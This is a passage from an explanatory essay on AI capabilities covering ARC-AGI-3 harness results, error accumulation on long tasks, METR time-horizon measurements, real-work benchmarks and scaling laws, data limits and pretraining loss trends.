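| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

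The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal's report. Under the standard harness alone, the record went from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, so the newer model was much better. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

Astra's 99.9% score also cost less than its 62.7% score ($18,817 versus $26,098), because a model that retains its earlier reasoning has less to redo. Constantin adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", a setting that OpenAI doesn't list for developers. At that setting, the model still has hundreds of turns in a game to write notes and read them back, so this is very different from answering in a single forward pass.

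### Where the limit was

Astra had the same weights in both runs, so the weights cannot explain the 37-point difference. The second harness stored what the model had written and gave it back, but contained no advice about the games. Astra explored the games and guessed their aims itself, and ARC Prize observed that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for keeping track of them. The standard harness measured the limit of a model that has to put everything worth remembering into its notes.

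That is still a limit of a kind, because a language model keeps nothing between requests unless something outside it stores the information, while a person taking the test has a working memory. But the limit is easy to remove, and products people use, such as Codex and ChatGPT, had already removed it by keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing long sessions.

Even with both settings on, Sol still scored about ten points below the average tester on the easier set of games, so memory was not its only problem.

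Harnesses differ in how much they contribute. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This reached 99% on the public games without changing the weights. But here people supplied the strategy, and a second model could replay any game that scored below 80, with the better score counting. The result shows what the models can do with good instructions, not whether they could come up with the method unaided.

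Chollet takes a similar position. In his reply to OpenAI, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. The emphasis was different in the *ARC-AGI-3* report, which had said that official scores would use no harness because a truly general system would not need help tailored to each task. The report's evidence was an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. Neither game was among the three, so the harness helped on one new game but not the other, which is weaker support for the policy than the report suggests.

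Small systems can also do without special memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open Chinese model that ran on one graphics card without internet access. It learned each game only through the text in its context window and files it wrote to record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its weights did not change during play, which counts against the idea that learning a new task requires changing them, at least for tasks that take a person a few minutes.

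Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, leaving out thinking time, tokens and money. Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 per game. Astra learns the games more efficiently than most people when measured by number of actions, but in September it was about 17 times less efficient when measured by cost.

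### Training for the test

A high score on a well-known benchmark may also reflect preparation for that benchmark. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of its own, whether or not anyone intended it. A company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The secret test puzzles are then much like the ones it trained on, even though it has never seen them.

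In one test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's chain of thought still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI's displays use for those numbers. Its training data clearly included such puzzles. This doesn't show how much its score depended on that training, since a model that recognizes the format of a puzzle still has to solve it.

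When ARC-AGI-3 launched, systems that did well on the grid puzzles scored below 1% on its games. One would expect such a drop if their skill were narrow, but OpenAI's experiment showed that some of it came from lost memory, which makes it harder to interpret.

For the third version, ARC Prize published only 25 games and kept back 110 others, which it deliberately made different from the public ones. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but they could still build thousands of new games in the same format. The rise in scores from 0.5% to 62.7% in just over five months could therefore have come from either better general learning or practice on similar games. Comparing these scores with scores on unfamiliar tasks in another format would help to separate the two explanations.

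### Replacing each test once it falls

Critics also object that the designers release a harder test whenever machines pass the old one, so that no result could ever show that machines have gained the missing ability. The designers do this openly, describing their target as the remaining gap between AI and people, which moves as AI improves. In 2024 Chollet also gave a condition for stopping, saying that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

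This answers the charge that the project is unfalsifiable, but the condition isn't tied to any particular ability. The ability thought to be missing has changed with each version, from recombining knowledge, to applying several rules at once, to exploring without instructions. Each failure was evidence about the systems of its time. The claim about ARC-AGI-1 was the most specific and has held up best. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, language models without reasoning still did poorly on those puzzles in March 2026, more than six years after Chollet published them.

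AI systems have reached high scores sooner on later versions of ARC-AGI. It took five years for any system to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, but GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within six months. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed because competition entries must run offline on limited hardware. The best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will focus on invention, meaning tasks that require a new idea because known ones are not enough. In April the foundation wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. By December it was citing AI-assisted proofs of famous mathematical problems as a sign of the same abilities that its games measure, though it said these problems had already been stated formally. A test of invention may not be easy for ordinary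 people, and if it isn't, a failure on ARC-AGI-4 would no longer show a gap between machines and most people.

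## Long tasks and whether errors accumulate

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take a person a few minutes, while many jobs take days. A model that can do every step of a long job may still fail to finish it, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Yann LeCun put this worry into a formula. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.)

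Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens only 0.004% of the time. A smaller *e* slows the decline but does not prevent it.

The argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that an error at one token doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that an error is never corrected later. The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about these assumptions.

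### How far a small gain in accuracy goes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turned the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish with probability *s* has a length of

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished in 50% of runs | In 80% of runs | In 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
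| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. The difference between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy would hardly show on a test of single steps, so progress can seem to have stopped while the length of task a model can finish is still growing quickly. LeCun used this formula to predict failure, but it also implies that small improvements in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. It gives no estimate of how hard those improvements are to achieve.

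### Adding numbers from a list

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models can carry out a long task when they need no plan and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the words are "apple" (34), "house" (−12) and "river" (50), in that order, the correct totals are 34, 22 and 72.

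All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models typically got through more turns before making a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, contrary to the premise of a constant error rate. The growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes could both have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers edited the record of previous turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the researchers inserted more errors, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

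Training a program to continue text could plausibly make it err more after earlier errors, since a page full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. This strengthens LeCun's argument for such models, because errors add up faster when each one makes others more likely than when they are independent.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every answer was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards success rather than likely continuations. Their setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem.

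The last experiment measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, no model could do more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432 and GPT-5 could do 2,176. The formula implies one error in about 540 steps for Gemini and one in about 9,750 for GPT-5, so they would have scored 99.81% and 99.99% on a test of single additions.

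These models date from 2025. The task is also easier in one respect than most long work, because a model can add the numbers in any order and in separate batches, while later steps in a real project usually depend on earlier ones. But the experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it has the right plan, which is how Sinha and colleagues explain Apple's Tower of Hanoi result.

### Which errors matter, and which get repaired

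A misspelled word in a long report rarely makes its conclusion wrong, while a wrong sign in a calculation may. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide tokens into *k* key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or on facts, and the rest, which the nearby words largely determine. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

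They cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are never wrong, the whole answer is correct about 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of error, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

The improvement is large, but it only postpones the decline. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, a 10,000-token answer has 900 key tokens, and the chance that all are right is about 0.01%. The decay stops being exponential only if *k* grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, perhaps because even a book rests on a limited number of decisions. But they also describe the share of key tokens as stable, which would make *k* grow in proportion to *n*. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all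 the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

The premise that a text never recovers from an error is weaker still. A reasoning model can write a wrong line and correct it before it answers. Suppose that at each step a model has a 1% chance of going wrong if it is on the right track, and a 10% chance of fixing its mistake if it is not. Its chance of being on the right track is then about 91% (0.10/0.11) after a thousand steps or a million. Under LeCun's premises, that chance would be 0.004% after a thousand steps.

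Much of the improvement in practice also seems to come from better recovery from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the research nonprofit METR, attributes models' growing success on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

### An argument that decay is unavoidable

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, tried to show that a single unbroken chain of reasoning must eventually lose its way, even when there are no choices to make. The theorem is about the model's "decision advantage" ρ, the probability its internal state gives to the correct conclusion minus the probability it gives to the opposite. After *L* steps,

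ρ(*L*) ≤ ρ₀ e^(−γ*L*)

where ρ₀ is the advantage at the start and γ is the rate of loss. The advantage falls below a chosen threshold τ by the length

*L*\* = (1/γ) ln(ρ₀/τ)

If each step loses 1% of the advantage, a model that starts at 0.98 drops below 0.1 after about 227 steps.

The theorem assumes that the model's state has limited precision, that every step adds some noise, that the model follows one path without going back, and that nothing outside the model corrects it. It also assumes that each step shrinks the difference between a right and a wrong chain of reasoning by at least a fixed proportion. Liao states that this last assumption is not derived. Most of the conclusion follows from that assumption alone, because anything that shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step decays exponentially.

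One reason to doubt that the proportion is large is that written tokens are discrete, so small amounts of noise need not build up in them. If a model writes "cup 3" and reads it back a thousand tokens later, the text is unchanged. Any real computer also has some chance of error at each step, but engineers make that chance so small that it hardly matters. For language models, the useful quantity is therefore the size of γ, which the theorem does not specify.

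Liao's paper recommends dividing long reasoning into segments shorter than *L*\*, with a reset between them, rather than concluding that it is impossible. Tools such as Codex already do something like this when they save notes and start a new context window, although the notes have to be correct.

### A million moves without an error

The system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in November 2025 made 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. The request for each move contained the current position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy to follow. The system discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. It repeated each request until one answer had appeared a set number of times more than any other.

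Voting works so well here because the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the required lead. If each vote is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative, and the votes are independent, then the right answer reaches a lead of *v* first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵛ)

Suppose *p* is 99%. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is effectively zero. With a lead of three votes, each move goes wrong about once in 970,000 times, and the run succeeds about 34% of the time. With a lead of four, it succeeds about 99% of the time and uses about four times as many requests as a run without voting. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

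By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several answers only marginally increased the length of the tasks models could complete in a single turn. A vote on each small step can stop an error before the next step uses it, while a vote at the end comes after each attempt has accumulated its own errors.

The method needs a task that can be divided into small steps that the model usually gets right. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish errors that vary between attempts, which voting removes, from gaps in knowledge, which make every attempt fail in the same way. The Tower of Hanoi run refutes the claim that a text generator's errors must ruin any sufficiently long task, but most long tasks have no rule for every step.

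### How METR measures long tasks

METR has a broader measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, first attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of each task. If one person finishes in four hours and another in nine, the task counts as six hours (the square root of 4 × 9).

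The model then attempts each task six times, inside a harness. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

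| Model | Released | Horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

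The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She explains that the intervals had become so wide because the best models were solving nearly all the tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on the length of task a text generator can complete, because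 any such limit would have to be well above the lengths at which earlier models failed.

### How solid the numbers are

The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

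ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently off by as much as people differ from one another. METR also leaves out attempts in which the person failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

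Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the systems barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The near-constant difficulty in that range is also evidence against a constant error rate per minute of work, which would make a 30-minute task much harder than a 2-minute one.

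### Success half the time

In METR's data, GPT-5's success depended much more on the task than on luck. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from independent slips at a constant rate, no more than about 7% of such tasks should come out the same way six times in a row. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model fails at random on half its attempts. Repeating an attempt also helps less than one might expect, because the model fails some tasks every time.

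Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours and the model does it correctly half the time. If checking takes an hour, the expert spends that hour and then still has to do the task half the time, for an average of six hours. If checking takes six hours, the average is eleven, and the expert would do better without the model. Where nobody can check the work in time, as when software controls a machine, even an 80% success rate is far too low.

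Horizons at higher reliability are much shorter. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR later raised the first figure, as the table shows. If the error rate were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through those two points, gives a horizon of about half a minute at 99%. If the curve for the model with a 27-hour horizon had the same shape, its horizon would be about five hours at 80% and six minutes at 99%. These are extrapolations into a region with little data, and the true values could be quite different.

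METR should therefore publish measured horizons at 95% or 99%, because employers would learn more from them than from the 50% figure. METR's stated reasons for not doing so are that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks would distort it. In the January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. If just 2% of the tasks in a set are impossible, no model can score 99% on it. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trend at 50%, since the trends at 50% and 80% are similar. But even if the growth rate is similar, the starting point is unknown. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon that is 16 times shorter lags by more than a year.

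### Paid projects and work inside companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so that people and models can attempt them fairly. Most jobs are less tidy. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did.

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects included 3D models, animated videos, architectural drawings and data analysis, and took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Reviewers compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system, an agent called Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Many of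 the rejected submissions were incomplete or of poor quality, and some contained files that did not open.

Those systems are now more than a year old, but a test from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two lead its general index of AI capabilities. This standard doesn't show how close the models came, because a draft that needs twenty minutes of correction fails it just as an unusable one does.

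In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that horizons on real work are also far shorter than forecasts suggest. Naam compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies with an extrapolation of METR's trend. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

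Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's horizon at 80% has to be shorter. But even five hours, the rough estimate above, would be about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some real requests may be too vague for anyone to fulfil, and the companies' measures may differ from METR's in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

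### What a failed project is evidence of

An agent may deliver a bad promotional video because it could not watch the result, had not been told that the client hates slow fades, or ran out of tokens halfway through. It may also have had everything it needed and still failed to detect that the sound was out of sync with the picture. A client would reject the video in every case, but only the last failure is good evidence of a limit in the model.

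Researchers can separate these causes by supplying what was missing and running the task again. Changing the harness alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The effect was smaller in METR's tests, where the estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes when METR moved the same tasks to new software. METR also checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish, because a run that stops when the tokens run out is weak evidence of what the model could have done.

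Missing context is harder to supply. METR's two-hour tasks are those that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. An experienced employee remembers why a previous design failed and which colleague to ask, and much of this isn't written down. A model could use this information if it had it, so the problem is partly how companies keep records.

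A lack of tools, context or money does not easily explain some failures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of METR's November tests, although everything needed for that task fits in a prompt. In another test, models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of them useful, though the models may not have known what METR needs. Both tasks require judgement, and a program cannot check the answers, so it is difficult to train models for them by reinforcement learning. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

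## Trends from scaling, and what researchers conclude from them

Time horizons measure completed tasks, whereas an older measure of progress tracks how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Since 2020, researchers have found that the error in these predictions falls smoothly as models, data and computing power grow. Some conclude from the smooth curve that larger models will keep improving. Others point out that the curve flattens, and conclude that the method is nearly exhausted.

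### A formula for prediction error

The error in question is the loss, the average of −ln P over the tokens that actually come next, where P is the probability the model gave each of them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarized the results in one formula:

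L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The term A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants chosen to fit the experiments. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

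Doubling the data shrinks the last term by about 22%, because 2 to the power −0.3658 is 0.776. Halving the term takes 6.7 times as much data. The table applies the corrected formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took about the same computing power to train.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
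| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla with twice the data | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.082 | 0.058 | 1.957 |

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of a tenfold increase in computing power for a larger model, with 5.5 times the weights but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and concluded that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text. To test this conclusion, they built Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tests with a quarter of the weights.

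The formula predicts diminishing returns. If model size and data grow together, using ten times the original computing power removes about a third of the loss above E, and removing half takes about 49 times the original computing power. Smaller gains from each new model therefore don't show that the formula has stopped holding.

### Why E is not a ceiling on ability

No program can predict fair coin flips with an average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69 per flip. Ordinary text is also partly unpredictable. For example, a reader can't know which month will follow "My sister was born in". Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which measures this unpredictability.

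The floor is different for each kind of text. Chinchilla needed 0.337 bits per byte to encode computer code from GitHub, but 0.675 for a large collection of books. OpenAI measures its base models on its own code, and the recent ones have a loss below 0.8, less than half the E in the formula above. Code is more predictable than prose, and the two figures are based on different ways of dividing text into tokens, so the lower loss doesn't mean these models have gone below the floor.

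A lower limit on a model's error in predicting human text is weak evidence of a limit on what the model can do, because the error is an average over all tokens and only a few may matter. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens depends on a one-token step that hardly anyone would think of. Raising the model's probability for that step from 1% to 50% cuts the loss on that token by ln 50, or 3.9, but cuts the average loss by only 0.004. Doubling Chinchilla's training data would cut its average loss by four times as much, yet the smaller cut may determine whether the model finds the proof. Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to reduce this loss, so it can improve the model a great deal while the base model's loss stays the same.

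### What was wrong with the first fit

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The formula as first printed, with E = 1.69 and β = 0.28, fitted the reconstructed data badly. One cause was that β had been rounded from 0.2849, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The other, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, was that the fitting software averaged the errors instead of adding them and so stopped too early.

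The published uncertainty was also far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast a model should grow with computing power. A range that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The faulty constants imply an optimum of about 70 training tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

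The practical advice to increase model size and data together still holds. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from the chart and found a range more than forty times as wide as the published one, but its central estimate still supports that advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the main results robust.

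The estimate of E is less reliable, because it comes from extending a curve and the correction alone moved it by about four standard errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger runs less and less accurately as the gap in computing power widens. The formula is therefore useful for planning the next training run, but it is a poor way to estimate where progress will end.

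### Running out of text

If data must grow along with models, the supply of text could become a limit. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for poor-quality text and for training on the same text several times. If the trends of the time continued, models would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. It could happen sooner if companies trained small models on far more text than the formula recommends, which makes them cheaper to run for a given level of ability.

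At 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the corrected formula is only 0.011. Taken literally, the formula implies that unlimited further text could lower the loss by no more than that. But the calculation extends the curve to 600 times the size of the largest dataset used to fit it, and the example of the proof shows that a difference of 0.01 can matter.

Developers can also use the same text more than once, as DeepMind did when Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) measured how quickly the benefit wears off. If U is the amount of distinct text and R the number of extra passes through it, the training is worth about as much as a single pass through

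U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

tokens of new text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the text, almost as much as new material. Forty are worth about 15 times, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16.

In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how far unlimited computing power could make up for a shortage of training text. They used only 200 million tokens and combined repeated passes over the text, larger networks, a much stronger penalty on large weights, and averaging the predictions of several models. Their best combination did as well as the usual recipe would with about five times as much text. The experiment was small, but it shows that the usual recipe, designed for plentiful text, wastes much of the text it is given.

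### Training on generated text

Models can also write new training text, but each generation of models trained this way can lose rare material that later generations don't recover. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a body of text mention a rare bird. In a random sample of 100 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none do. A model trained on that sample won't mention the bird, and neither will a model trained on the first model's output.

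In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that language models degrade when each is trained on text from the one before, and called this model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

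The result depends on discarding the original text. In April 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation learns from data produced by the previous one. If the new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. If the new data are added to the old, the error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65. Their experiments with language models were consistent with this. Accumulating data is also much closer to what companies do, since they have no reason to delete the text they already have.

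Generated text can even help training. In a 2025 study, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and found that web pages reworded by a language model were no better than ordinary ones when used alone. With large amounts of data, however, models trained on one-third reworded and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on ordinary text. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025, compared repeating the same texts ten times in training with using ten rewordings once each. The model correctly answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions when trained on the repeated texts and 28.9% when trained on the rewordings.

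Rewording gives the model more varied practice with the facts it has, but it adds no facts, so it can't replace text about things nobody has written down. In mathematics and programming, however, a program can check generated solutions and discard the wrong ones, so the remaining text may contain something new. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that the leading companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but they leave open how far it can extend a body of text without making models worse. The companies have not published enough to settle that.

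### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that larger models were no longer improving as expected. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

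By then the companies were turning to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI's o1 had solved 74% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, although each equal gain took several times as much computing power as the last.

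Outsiders could not check what had happened to pretraining until November 2026, when OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining loss is the best guide to the pace of AI progress and that companies should use it to agree on common limits. Anthropic then released its own loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists the losses of several OpenAI models next to their scores on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

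| Model | Loss of the base model | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run helped. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore treats a model's loss as a rough lower bound on its abilities, not an upper one. Kaplan led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

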